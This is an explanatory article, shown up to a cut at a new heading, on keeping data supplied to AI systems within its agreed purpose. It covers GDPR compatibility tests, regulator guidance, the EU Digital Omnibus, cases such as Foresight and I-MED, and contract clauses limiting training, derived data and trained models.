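# Keeping third-party data within its agreed purpose in AI systems

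## What it means to hold AI data to an agreed purpose

Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation must collect data for stated purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) dates the rule to the beginnings of data protection law, which governs information about people. Those who supply data to AI systems now ask for much the same thing, whether or not the data is about people. For example, a publisher may license its archive for one product, or a company may let a chatbot read its files on condition that nobody trains a model on them.

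A provider is a person or organisation that supplies data to someone else's AI system, and a receiver is the organisation that takes in the data and trains or runs the system. A secondary use is any use beyond the purpose for which the provider first supplied the data. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) argues that informed consent would be worth nothing if firms could use the data for new purposes whenever they liked. Licences also depend on limits to secondary use. A publisher that cannot rely on those limits will probably refuse to license its data, or charge for every use it can imagine.

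### Who supplies data, and at which stage

Training data is used to set or change a model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. A finished model processes inference data to produce an answer. AI systems use providers' data in both ways.

Pre-training is the first and largest round of training, and much of its data comes from websites whose owners never dealt with the receiver. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a legal and technical study of a large web-scraped dataset called CommonPool, considers what would follow if a developer used it to build a face recognition system for the police. People who put their holiday photographs online did not agree to that use. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls this kind of scraping "invisible processing" because people often do not know it is happening. In the consultation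 that the ICO (2024) summarised, many respondents from the creative industries argued that developers could instead license datasets directly from publishers.

In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular job. The data may come from a business customer building its own application on someone else's model.

Evaluation data is used to test models, and its providers often want it kept out of training altogether, since a model that has been trained on the test questions can score well even if it performs poorly on new ones. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) introduces a medical benchmark built from hospital records; its terms bar anyone from training the tested models on it or deploying it in clinics. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, has different terms. Users may evaluate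 models on it for research, but they may not train a generative model to impersonate the clinical service that the consultations came from, and they must disclose any of its content that ends up in training data.

The remaining stages occur during inference. In retrieval, the system looks up stored documents when it receives a question and adds them to the model's input. Users also supply data directly through prompts and uploads. Research archives have made rules for inference too. PhysioNet, an archive of medical research data, hosts MIMIC, a family of de-identified hospital datasets that researchers often want to run through commercial language models. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) requires that outside services retain none of the data, and advises researchers to check that a service will not train on it or let staff read it.

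A file can easily change stage. A contract that a customer uploads for a summary is inference data, but it becomes training data if the receiver keeps it and adds it to a later fine-tuning run. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes defaults to prevent this in AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The agent would use data only for the task the user requested, and nobody could use that data to train, fine-tune, improve or evaluate models unless the user had said they could.

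### Purpose and its neighbours

The best-known statement of the rule is Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Biega and Finck split it into two parts. Purpose specification requires an organisation to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and to settle them before collection starts. Compatible use forbids later processing that is incompatible with those purposes. Under the legal test, compatibility depends on factors such as what people could reasonably expect. In their example, a firm that collects a postal address for billing may not then use it to recommend products by location.

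Purpose limitation governs what someone does with data they properly hold. People easily confuse it with three other protections: access control, which determines who may open the data; confidentiality, which determines who may learn what the data reveals, and about whom; and data minimisation, which limits how much data an organisation may gather.

The PhysioNet agreement, which researchers must sign before they can open restricted datasets, puts most of these in separate clauses. The researcher promises not to share access with anyone else, not to try to identify any individual or institution, and to keep the data physically and electronically secure. Another clause limits the purpose to lawful scientific research. A researcher could keep all the other promises and still break this one, for instance by training a commercial product on a secure computer that nobody else can access.

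Minimisation depends on purpose, because nobody can judge whether data is necessary without knowing what it is for. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the example of a pizza delivery service, which should not collect its customers' religious or political views because it does not need them. The service does need each customer's address, but whether it may sell that address to an insurer depends on the purpose for which it was collected.

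In England in 2025, doctors questioned whether patient data was being used outside its agreed purpose, even though access to it was tightly controlled. Researchers at University College London and King's College London had trained Foresight, a model that predicts health outcomes, on de-identified health service records of about 57 million people. According to King's College London, the pilot ran entirely inside NHS England's secure research platform, where both the records and the model stayed under control. Some of the records came from GPs (family doctors), and NHS England's notice for that dataset describes its use "for COVID-19 purposes only". Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that a joint committee of two doctors' bodies said it had not known the data was going into an AI model, and that NHS England paused the work. The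 chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) wanted to be sure that data "isn't being used beyond its scope", according to a statement from the RCGP (2025).

NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* presents the model as a way to predict health outcomes after the pandemic, which ties it at least loosely to the original purpose. But King's College London lists heart attacks among the events it might predict, and keeping the data on a secure platform cannot settle whether predicting heart attacks counts as Covid research.

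Duties to keep data confidential do not necessarily limit what it is used for, as an Australian case shows. Between 2020 and 2022 I-MED, the country's largest diagnostic imaging network, gave the AI company Annalise.ai fewer than 30 million patient studies (a study is one complete imaging session) to train a diagnostic model. I-MED did not tell the patients or ask for their consent. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), closed its inquiries in July 2025 without action, because I-MED had removed identifying details well enough that the scans no longer counted as personal information. The privacy law's limits on secondary use therefore did not apply, so any limit had to come from the contract. The OAIC lists four duties that I-MED placed on Annalise.ai: do nothing that would make patients identifiable, do not disclose or publish the data, store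 it securely, and report any personal information that arrives by mistake. These duties protect patients' identities and custody of the data, but they do not restrict which models Annalise.ai could build with the scans. The contract may have held other terms.

### An invented example: one set of X-rays, one model

In an invented case, a hospital group supplies 200,000 chest X-rays to a company building a pneumonia-triage model, which sorts incoming X-rays so that radiologists read the likely pneumonia cases first. The company may use the X-rays to train and test that model. Once the model works, the hospital group sends the company live X-rays from its wards, and the company may run the model on them and return the results. The hospital group forbids all other uses.

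The hospital group is the provider and the company is the receiver. The 200,000 images are training and evaluation data, and the live images are inference data. The company would break the agreement if it trained a second model, say for rib fractures, on the original images. It would also break the agreement if it kept the live X-rays to improve the triage model. The hospital group agreed to that model, but it permitted the use of live images only for inference. Both uses would break the agreement even if no outsider saw the images.

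### Three strains that AI puts on the rule

#### Copies are cheap and hard to trace

The company needs a working copy of the X-rays, and probably backups, resized versions and a second copy for the test team. Any of these could train a different model as well as the original could. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who holds released data can feed it into any model, and that licences, terms of use and access restrictions cannot physically stop them.

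Even a careful receiver may not know where every copy of the data is. PhysioNet warns that a service that promises zero retention may still fall short because of its internal processing, logging or caching, and says it cannot itself verify what outside services do. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 language models on questions about hospital reports, ran everything through two cloud platforms and confirmed zero retention on both. The researchers followed the rule as well as circumstances allowed, but the data provider still has to take the zero retention on trust. Biega and Finck found the same weakness in the privacy policies of large online services, where outsiders have virtually no means of checking the stated purposes against practice.

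#### Training outlasts the data

During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors on the examples. Deleting the examples afterwards does not reverse the adjustments. If the hospital group withdraws and the company erases all 200,000 X-rays, the triage model keeps whatever accuracy it gained from them. The company could also use the triage model's parameters as the starting point for its fracture model without opening the hospital group's X-rays again. The parties should decide beforehand whether that counts as a use of the data.

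Some of the data itself may survive as well. The ICO's view is that generative models (models that produce text, images or other content) may embed training data in a form that allows someone to retrieve it, although it wants more research into when this happens. Singapore's data protection commission listed similar risks in guidelines of July 2026, Tabla, a Singapore newspaper, reported: outsiders might reconstruct sensitive records from a model, and developers may find it difficult to remove or correct information after training. In 2021 Biega and Finck had already counted the lack of any practical way to take personal data out of a trained model, short of considerable economic and environmental cost, among the main obstacles to purpose limitation. Five years on the problem is still open, and the ICO accepts as much, according to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control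 AI agents. Can you answer?*

#### A general-purpose model has no fixed use

A general-purpose model can serve many tasks, most of them unknown when its developer trains it. The ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence* gives the example of one language model that answers customer emails in one application and drafts legal contracts in another. When different organisations build the model and the application, the application's developer may decide what to build only after the model exists. In that case, a person whose data went into the model could not have agreed to the application when the model was trained, because nobody had thought of it yet.

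The ICO treats collecting the data, developing the model and developing an application as separate purposes, and wants developers to define each one. In response to its consultation, developers said it is hard to state a purpose at the training stage because a model's uses are open-ended. Civil society groups and the creative industries said "developing a model" is too broad to count as a purpose, and some thought no developer could define one specific enough. Some financial firms that build on other people's models worried that a purpose fixed during development would limit what they could do later. Most respondents agreed that a purpose is easier to define for fine-tuning, because the developer has a particular use in mind.

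Abandoning purpose limitation seems premature, though some critics have concluded that it should go. Biega and Finck quote two legal scholars, Moerel and Prins, who wrote in 2016 that it "will have to be abandoned" in the face of big data. Stating a purpose is very hard for a model that is meant to do anything but only slightly hard for one that just sorts chest X-rays, and much of the data that providers care about most, including medical scans, goes to narrower models. The hospital group can say exactly what its images are for, but it has much more trouble with copies and with parameters.

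### The provider must decide before the receiver knows

A narrow agreement, though, requires knowledge that the parties may not yet have. The hospital group needs to know which model and which task its X-rays will serve to weigh the risk to patients and write a meaningful limit. The company often cannot say until it has tried the data. The hospital group's machines, patients and labelling habits may differ from those behind the company's other images, so the X-rays might improve the triage model a lot, hardly improve it, or make it worse. They might also suit a different model better.

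This ordinarily happens in machine learning, even when the receiver is not being evasive. *The European Union general data protection regulation* notes that the purpose of the technique is to find patterns that people did not anticipate. Biega and Finck make the related point that when online services collect data to improve themselves, it is often unclear whether the data will improve the results, and which parts of it would.

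Trying the data is already a use of it. If the trial involves training, the data changes the model's parameters, and those changes remain even if the company decides against the data and returns it. The parties could avoid the problem by agreeing on a vague purpose, such as "medical AI research", but that would also allow the fracture model. If they instead name the triage model at the outset, the company might pay for 200,000 images that don't improve it.

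A small trial before the main release makes the early choice somewhat easier. PhysioNet (2026) offers a demonstration subset of one MIMIC dataset for download, while its restricted datasets need an account that meets their access requirements. A researcher can use a subset to check formats and test code, but it may be too small to show how the full set would benefit a model. Better technology does not remove the need to choose early either. Wang and colleagues propose model-specific authorisation, in which data is released in a form that only one designated model can use. A provider who wants that protection has to designate the model before releasing anything.

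## Defining the permitted purpose under data protection law

The GDPR requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to state a purpose. In the invented example, the hospital group is a controller, and so is the company if it decides for itself what to do with the X-rays.

Their agreement begins with the pneumonia-triage model. The GDPR applies from the day the hospital group took each X-ray. It took them to treat patients, so training any model on them is a further use that needs justifying. But if its notice had told patients when it took the X-rays that it would use them both for their care and to build a tool that spots pneumonia, the notice would cover the triage model from the outset, because a controller may collect data for more than one purpose.

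### Specifying the purpose

Under Article 5(1)(b), a purpose must be specified, explicit and legitimate. Biega and Finck explain these terms using 2013 guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection regulators. A specified purpose is precise enough for the controller to work out which safeguards it needs, so "improving user experience" or "for commercial purposes" would generally be too vague. An explicit purpose is one the controller has stated clearly. A legitimate purpose complies with the rest of the law, including employment and discrimination law.

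Regulators have enforced the requirement to specify a purpose. In 2014 the Dutch authority issued a cease and desist order against Google, arguing that "the provision of the Google service" was too vague. But Biega and Finck doubt that specification restricts controllers very much, because a controller can usually comply by wording its purpose more precisely. A video service that may not say "improving user experience" can say that it wants to provide personalised video recommendations. The hospital group could have listed pneumonia, rib fractures and tumours in its notice, and each would have been specific. Specification does make a controller think about its purpose and commit to it before collecting data. The other half of Article 5(1)(b), compatible use, then holds the controller to that commitment. Biega and Finck consider compatible use a much stronger constraint.

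### Testing a new use for compatibility

A new purpose is not automatically incompatible with the old one. Unless people have consented to the new use or a specific law permits it, Article 6(4) tells the controller to consider five factors:

- The link between the original purpose and the new one. A use that follows naturally from the first is easier to justify.
- The context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the people in it. Their reasonable expectations count here.
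- The nature of the data. Health data and criminal records call for more caution.
- The possible consequences of the new use for those people.
- Safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes).

The list of factors in Article 6(4) is not exhaustive, and the factors have no set weights. The cases below are invented, and lawyers could disagree about all of them.

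The company might propose reusing the images to train a second triage model, for rib fractures. The two purposes are closely linked, since both models help the same radiologists get to urgent X-rays sooner. Patients may well expect a hospital to improve how it reads X-rays, though fewer would expect a private company to do it. The consequences for them are slight, because nobody uses a training image to decide anything about the person in it, and the company can work with coded images on a secure system. Health data is sensitive, which counts against the reuse, but on balance the new purpose is probably compatible with the original one. The reuse would still break the agreement, since a provider is free to set a tighter limit than the GDPR does.

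A general-purpose model is harder to defend. The company cannot show a close link between pneumonia triage and uses it cannot name, and the consequences of those uses are hard to assess. Few patients would expect their chest X-rays to help build a chatbot. Safeguards also weaken once other organisations build their own applications on the model. Reusing the X-rays for a general-purpose model would probably fail, though a model limited to reading chest images for radiologists would have a better chance.

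Insurance pricing fails on almost every factor. It has no real link with treatment, and patients gave the hospital group their data in a relationship of medical confidence. They could pay higher premiums or be unable to buy cover. Pseudonymisation would not help much, since a model trained on coded X-rays could still lead to higher prices for people with similar lungs.

Biega and Finck also suggest a way to measure compatibility. If a controller defines its purpose as improving a performance score, a second purpose might count as compatible when its score tends to rise with the first. In their example, a shop collects product ratings to recommend hiking gear, and the same ratings also improve its recommendations for hiking clothes. They warn that such correlations may be spurious. The test also covers only the link between purposes. Signs of lung disease might improve an insurer's pricing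 model as well as the triage model, so the reuse that would harm patients most could pass the test.

According to the Working Party's guidance, a controller whose new purpose is incompatible with the original one cannot simply pick another legal ground from Article 6. It can ask people for consent, rely on a law that authorises the use, or anonymise the data so that the GDPR no longer applies. Biega and Finck doubt that consent protects people well, because most people do not understand what happens to their data.

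### Health data and research

Using X-rays must satisfy Article 9 as well as the compatibility test. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data and other sensitive categories unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care, or research with a basis in law. This ban applies to AI training, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out. The medical-care exception lets the hospital group read a patient's X-ray, but it may not cover a company's product development. Even the fracture model would therefore need its own exception.

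Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR presumes that further use for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, provided the controller applies safeguards such as data minimisation. The presumption does not lift the ban in Article 9. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages at its start, define research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Biega and Finck point out that research is hard to separate from product development inside technology companies. At Google, for instance, research scientists work in engineering teams and many of them develop products.

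France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, says privately funded work should normally meet all five of these criteria to count as scientific research: it aims at new results, rests on original ideas, has an uncertain outcome, follows a planned and budgeted method, and produces findings that others can reproduce or transfer to a wider field. A fracture model built by a standard method would probably fail on originality, and perhaps on uncertainty. The CNIL says a proof of concept for machine learning that needs less training data could qualify if it belonged to a documented scientific project meant for publication.

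The same presumption covers statistics, and Biega and Finck think training a model on many people's data might sometimes qualify, even if applying the model to one person does not. That would hardly help the company, because under the recitals nobody may use statistical results to support decisions about a particular person, and a triage model is used to decide whose X-ray a radiologist reads first.

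### Stating a purpose when the uses are unknown

The CNIL's guidance distinguishes systems with a known use from those without one. If a developer builds a system for a single operational use and the purpose of that use is proper, the purpose of development is proper too. The CNIL gives the example of an organisation that uses photographs taken on board trains to develop software that measures how crowded the trains are. The same reasoning would apply to the pneumonia model.

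The CNIL accepts that the developer of a general-purpose system cannot list every future application, but the developer must name the type of system and the capabilities it can reasonably foresee. "Development of a generative AI model" is not specific enough because it omits the capabilities, and neither is a model "to identify a person's age", which omits the type of system. The CNIL accepts the description of a large language model that can answer questions, generate text according to context, translate, summarise, correct and classify text, and analyse feelings. It also recommends, as good practice, that developers name the riskiest foreseeable capabilities and any functions they have excluded by design.

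The CNIL accepts a description of a language model that developers are able to write, but it would fit almost any language model on the market and excludes very few uses. A patient who read it would learn what the model can do, but not whether an insurer or a hospital would use it. The recommendations about risky and excluded functions would tell the patient more, but they are optional.

The ICO, which applies the UK's version of the GDPR, wants a separate purpose for each stage of a model's life. In its consultation, it also said that a developer who reuses a dataset to train another model must check whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. A key factor is what people reasonably expected when the processing of their data began.

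That check is easier for an organisation that deals with the people directly, as the hospital group does. For developers who do not, the ICO suggests publicity campaigns, prominent privacy information, and safeguards such as anonymisation. But a publicity campaign that starts after data is collected cannot change what people expected at the time, so it can only really help with data collected later.

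The ICO also warned that developers who state a very broad purpose will struggle to show why they need particular kinds of personal data. At the early stages, it expects them to consider what the model will be able to do and what kinds of deployment could result. This is close to the CNIL's list of capabilities, but the ICO then requires a more detailed purpose for each application. The stage-by-stage approach probably suits general-purpose models better because the purpose is revisited once the use is known, but by then the personal data has already shaped the model.

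### What the AI Act requires developers to record

Article 10 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of high-risk systems to have data governance practices that cover where their data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of its collection. It also sets standards for data quality. The triage model would probably count as high-risk, since the category includes medical devices that need outside assessment.

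For the X-rays, the company would have to record that the hospital group collected them for patient care and for a pneumonia tool. The record would not make a reuse lawful, but an inspector could compare it with what the company built. The Act's documentation rules for general-purpose models, whose uses are the hardest to foresee, cover the source of the training data and how the developer obtained it, but not the purpose for which it was originally collected.

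An exception in Article 10 also lets developers use sensitive data to find and correct bias. Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, argues that Article 10's exceptions weaken purpose limitation where people need it most, according to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026). Later, on 29 June 2026, the Council of the EU adopted a separate law that amends the AI Act and sets fixed dates for its rules to apply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

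### Can purpose limitation survive data-driven technology?

Tal Zarsky, a law professor, argued in *Incompatible* (2017) that the GDPR does not fit the way organisations analyse large amounts of data. Such analysis looks for patterns that nobody predicted, so neither the controller nor the people the data describes can know all its uses when it is collected. To comply, a controller must either go back to those people whenever it finds a new use, which is expensive, or keep to the uses it foresaw and give up discoveries. Zarsky expected that organisations would ignore many of the rules, or that Europe would get worse analysis and less innovation without necessarily gaining any privacy.

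Biega and Finck accept that reuse can be beneficial. Recordings from voice-operated devices, for instance, might train software that predicts a speaker's health. But they deny that the principle is obsolete, arguing in part that data-driven systems can work with much less data than they use now. They cite a 2008 study by Krause and Horvitz, in which collecting more features about each user brought diminishing returns in personalised search. In simulations by Biega and other colleagues, search and recommendation systems still worked well after the researchers randomly shuffled queries or ratings between user profiles.

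Biega and Finck also suggest that a controller could replace "service improvement" with a statement of which function will improve and how it will measure the change. A search engine company might promise to rank relevant documents a certain number of places higher than it could without the personal data. If the data brought no such improvement, the company would have no purpose for collecting it. They admit that this is not straightforward, because different measures of performance often give conflicting results, and regulators would have to decide whether a service must improve for its users on average or for each person who supplies data.

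Zarsky worried about uses that a developer cannot foresee, and a system that works with half the data may still have them. The evidence about quantity therefore mostly doesn't answer his objection. The proposal to measure improvement answers it better, but only works where somebody can name the task. The company could promise that its model will halve the time before a radiologist sees a likely pneumonia case, and then test whether the X-rays help. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot make a single promise like that. So Biega and Finck seem right about narrow systems, but Zarsky's argument still has force for general-purpose models, where regulators have settled for a list of capabilities.

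### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change the GDPR's rules on AI training. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the package would save €5 billion by 2029 if it performs as promised. A new Article 88c would let developers rely on legitimate interest to use personal data for AI. This ground, already in Article 6, lets a controller use data without consent unless people's interests and rights outweigh its reasons.

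The member states negotiating in the Council at first opposed Article 88c in their draft of 15 April 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. But by 3 September, a draft from Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings in the second half of 2026, included the clause as number 88bis. *GDPR Doesn't Need Weakening. It Needs Enforcing* (Dunkel, 2026) quotes the wording, which would let a controller rely on its own legitimate interest when it uses personal data to build or operate AI.

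The Council agreed its negotiating position, which includes the AI clause, on 21 October 2026. According to *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy campaign group noyb, the text refers to two existing parts of the GDPR: the right to object in Article 21 and the controller's duty in Article 24 to take technical and organisational measures.

The position also keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. It defines scientific research by principles, exempts it from some obligations, and adds safeguards to a proposed exception for sensitive data in AI systems, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). That exception could matter to the company, since Article 9 is the main obstacle to using health data without consent.

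None of this is law yet, and the existing GDPR applies until a new law takes effect. The European Parliament has no agreed position, and its two lead negotiators disagree. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda". In October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments to their first draft. Parliament must settle its position, which it expects to do in February 2027, before it can start negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission.

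Supporters mostly make an economic case. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, as saying the changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Salla believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Supporters also argue that the clause provides legal certainty. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, had already accepted in its Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interest can sometimes cover AI development. On this view, Article 88c just writes that position into law, and ztfr.eu says it "clarifies, but it does not transform".

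noyb reads the clause very differently and calls it "digital expropriation". It argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over those of people who never used an AI company's services and whose data is decades old. The references to Articles 21 and 24 add nothing, in its view, because both articles would apply anyway. It also expects the largest American companies to gain most, since few European firms have as much data or capital.

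Ströbele Romero reports that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia shared parts of this concern, objecting that a special rule for AI breaks with the GDPR's practice of treating all technologies alike. The right to object may also have little effect in practice, because objecting after training does not undo what the model has learned.

noyb's word "automatically" may go too far. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis, and Article 6 requires a controller to weigh its interests against people's rights. Much depends on whether regulators would still do that weighing case by case or treat the new clause as having settled it.

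The two accounts also differ on Germany. According to noyb, Germany supported the change, but Rudl reports that it voted with Austria and Estonia against the Council's position. Both could be true, since the German complaints Rudl describes are about cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment rather than AI training.

A legal ground and a compatible purpose are separate requirements. The wording Dunkel quotes supplies a legal ground but does not mention compatibility. If the final law keeps that wording, a company that wanted to train a chatbot on patients' X-rays would apparently still have to pass the compatibility test. noyb expects a much wider effect in practice, with large platforms reusing almost everything they have stored.

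### Where data protection law stops

These rules cover only personal data. If the hospital group anonymised the X-rays thoroughly, the GDPR would not stop the company from using them for the fracture model, a general-purpose model or insurance pricing. Australian law left the same gap in the I-MED case. Anonymisation is difficult, as Biega and Finck stress, and a developer that gets it wrong is still bound by the GDPR.

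Coded data can be personal data for one party and not for another. The hospital group holds the key that links codes to patients, so the X-rays remain personal data for it, but they may not be for a company without the key. Ströbele Romero reports that the Council's draft of 2 October still allowed coded data to count as non-personal for certain recipients. Purpose limitation could then fail to bind the party most likely to reuse the X-rays.

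Much of the data that providers supply, such as readings from factory machines, engineering drawings and source code, was never about people. EU law sets no general limit on the purposes for which such data may be used. A receiver that obtains it lawfully may use it for anything that no other rule forbids, so the provider has to rely on a contract, a licence or copyright to limit its use. Copyright protects original works, which would include most source code but probably not a machine's temperature readings. It may not protect an X-ray either, and in that case the hospital group would depend on its contract.

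## Writing the restriction into contracts and licences

A contract can fill the gaps that data protection law leaves, but it binds only those who agree to it, and only to what its clauses cover. Morgan Lewis, a US law firm, warns customers in its guide *Key Considerations When Allowing a Vendor to Train Its AI Models* not to confuse owning data with controlling it. The clauses about use matter more than the clause about ownership, because a customer can keep ownership of every file and still give the supplier a right to build models from those files, possibly indefinitely.

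The table below shows seven clauses from an invented contract between a law firm and the supplier of an AI tool that summarises the firm's documents. Embeddings are lists of numbers that software computes from a text or image so that it can find similar ones.

| Clause | Loose wording | What the loose wording lets through | Tight wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted task | "to provide and improve our services" | Work on any product the supplier sells, now or later | "only to summarise documents for the firm" |
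| Stages of use | "to develop and operate the tool" | Training, fine-tuning and testing on the firm's documents | "to run the model on the documents, but not to train, fine-tune or evaluate any model" |
| Derived data | "customer data means the files the firm uploads" | Free use of summaries, logs, embeddings and synthetic copies | "customer data includes everything the supplier makes from the files" |
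| Trained models | No mention of models | Keeping a model that learned from the files, and building others from it | "customer data includes the parameters of any model that learned from it" |
| Onward transfer | "may share data with partners" | Partners using the data under their own terms | "may share data only with the subcontractors in Annex A, who must first accept these limits" |
| Deletion | "will delete the files when the contract ends" | Keeping backups and derived data | "will delete every copy, backup and derivative within 30 days and confirm this in writing" |
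| Audit | "will answer reasonable questions" | Assurances that the firm cannot check | "will let the firm's auditor inspect logs and training records" |

### Task and stage

Permission to "improve", "build" or "enhance" a service can authorise model training, according to *Contracting for AI Model Training*, a guide by Venable, another US law firm. These words were routine in software contracts long before suppliers added AI to their products, so a customer who accepts them today may agree to training without noticing.

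The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has tried much tighter wording. The draft clause in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in March, let a contractor use government data only to perform the contract, to provide the support and maintenance the contract required, and for any other use that the contracting officer had authorised in writing. Its examples of forbidden uses included training, fine-tuning or otherwise improving any AI model, and guiding the contractor's own marketing, sales or strategy. The examples help, but the short list of permitted purposes protects the data better because it also excludes uses that nobody thought to forbid.

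*GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) explains that GSA was acting under M-25-22, a 2025 White House Office of Management and Budget memo on buying AI. Under the memo, agencies are to stop contractors from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. GSA's draft also covered models that a contractor keeps for itself. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that a second draft in June kept the ban on training.

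A contract should deal with training, fine-tuning, evaluation and inference separately. One that mentions only training may leave a developer free to evaluate models on the data, which does not change their parameters but helps the developer choose which model to sell. GSA's examples did not name evaluation, but its list of permitted purposes would probably still have stopped a contractor from testing an unrelated product on government files.

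### When a supplier may train on its customers' inputs

Under the GDPR, a processor is an organisation that handles personal data on a controller's behalf and under its instructions. The law firm in the table is a controller, and the supplier of its summarising tool is normally its processor. Engfeldt and Tam, in *Can processors use data to train AI*, explain that a processor may use the data to perform the service the customer ordered. That could include fine-tuning a model for that customer.

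If the supplier trains on the customer's data for its own purposes, for example to improve a model that it sells to everyone, it is a controller for that training under the GDPR and needs its own legal basis. The customer is then giving personal data to another controller. The customer may first need the consent of the people the data describes, and under some US state laws sharing the data may count as selling it.

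If a contract does not say whether a supplier may use customer data to improve its services, the answer can depend on which American law applies. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets a supplier use personal information to build or improve the services it provides to the customer unless the contract forbids it. HIPAA, the federal law on health records, instead lists some extra uses that a hospital may choose to permit. Engfeldt and Tam suggest that a supplier without such permission may not be able to use patient data to improve its services at all.

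Engfeldt and Tam advise suppliers to ask for an instruction rather than a permission or licence, since a licence suggests that the supplier has its own purposes. This helps only if the training really serves the customer. Whether a supplier is a processor is a question of fact, as they acknowledge, so a supplier that trains its general product on customers' files does not become a processor by calling the permission an instruction.

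A complete ban on training is not always best for the customer because, as Venable points out, a model that never trains on customers' data does not improve over time. As a compromise, the supplier can train a separate copy of the model that only this customer uses. The data is then much less likely to reach other customers, though the copy may cost more and miss improvements to the shared model. A hospital group that wanted a triage model to adapt to its own X-ray machines could agree to this.

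Leading AI developers have generally set different defaults for personal and business accounts. In 2025 OpenAI trained on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, but did not train on data from business accounts or its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) unless the customer opted in. In August 2025 Anthropic started asking people with personal Claude accounts whether it could train on their chats. The switch was on by default, and users who left it on also agreed to let Anthropic keep the data for up to five years. The change did not apply to business accounts.

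Developers revise these terms often, so a customer should check the current version and keep a dated copy. The customer should also tell its staff which accounts to use. If a doctor uploads a hospital file to a personal account, the terms of that account apply, not the hospital's contract with the developer.

### Derived data

GSA's March draft counted metadata, logs, synthetic data, anonymised data, and any corrections or annotations to what the government had submitted as government data, as well as the model's answers. It excluded technical measurements such as processing times and token counts (a measure of how much text the model handled), provided they contained no government data and did not show how the government used the system. Suppliers need these figures for billing and capacity planning.

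The final version, which took effect on 19 October 2026, defines this last idea as "government usage context". According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the term covers records that exist because the government used the model and that either reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. The definition applies to records taken together as well as individually. For example, a sudden run of searches about one company could reveal an investigation, even if each log entry looked harmless.

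A clause that limits purpose should also cover de-identified copies of the data. Suppliers often ask for the right to train shared models on de-identified data, and Venable warns that it can still contain confidential or valuable information.

### Whether a trained model counts as derived data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, strictly limits the use of its controlled-access genomic data in generative AI. Researchers can obtain this data only for approved projects. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classes any generative model developed with the data, including the model's parameters, as a "data derivative". Researchers may train such a model if NIH has approved that use, but they may share it only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it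 when the project closes. They can ask to renew the project to keep using the model.

NIH adopted these limits because a model might disclose the data that went into it, and it described them as temporary, pending fuller guidance. NIH (2025) then asked researchers for ways to reduce such leaks without hindering useful work. In December, NIH (2025) proposed changes to the wider policy on sharing genomic data.

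GSA's March draft dealt with the same problem through ownership. The government would own any model that a contractor customised for it, and the contractor could not use that model for anyone else but would keep the base model it had started from. This division works well if the contractor fine-tunes a separate copy, but it would be hard to apply if the contractor had trained the base model on the government's data. The draft avoided that difficulty by forbidding such training.

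The parties to a contract can define a model as derived data without waiting for courts to decide whether a model is a derivative of its training data under copyright law. But if the hospital group copied the NIH rule, the company would have to destroy the triage model when the project ended and could never sell it, so the company would probably turn down the deal. The hospital group could instead let the company keep the triage model but forbid it to build any other model from that one. The company would then have a product but could not start the fracture model from the triage model's parameters.

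### Passing the data on

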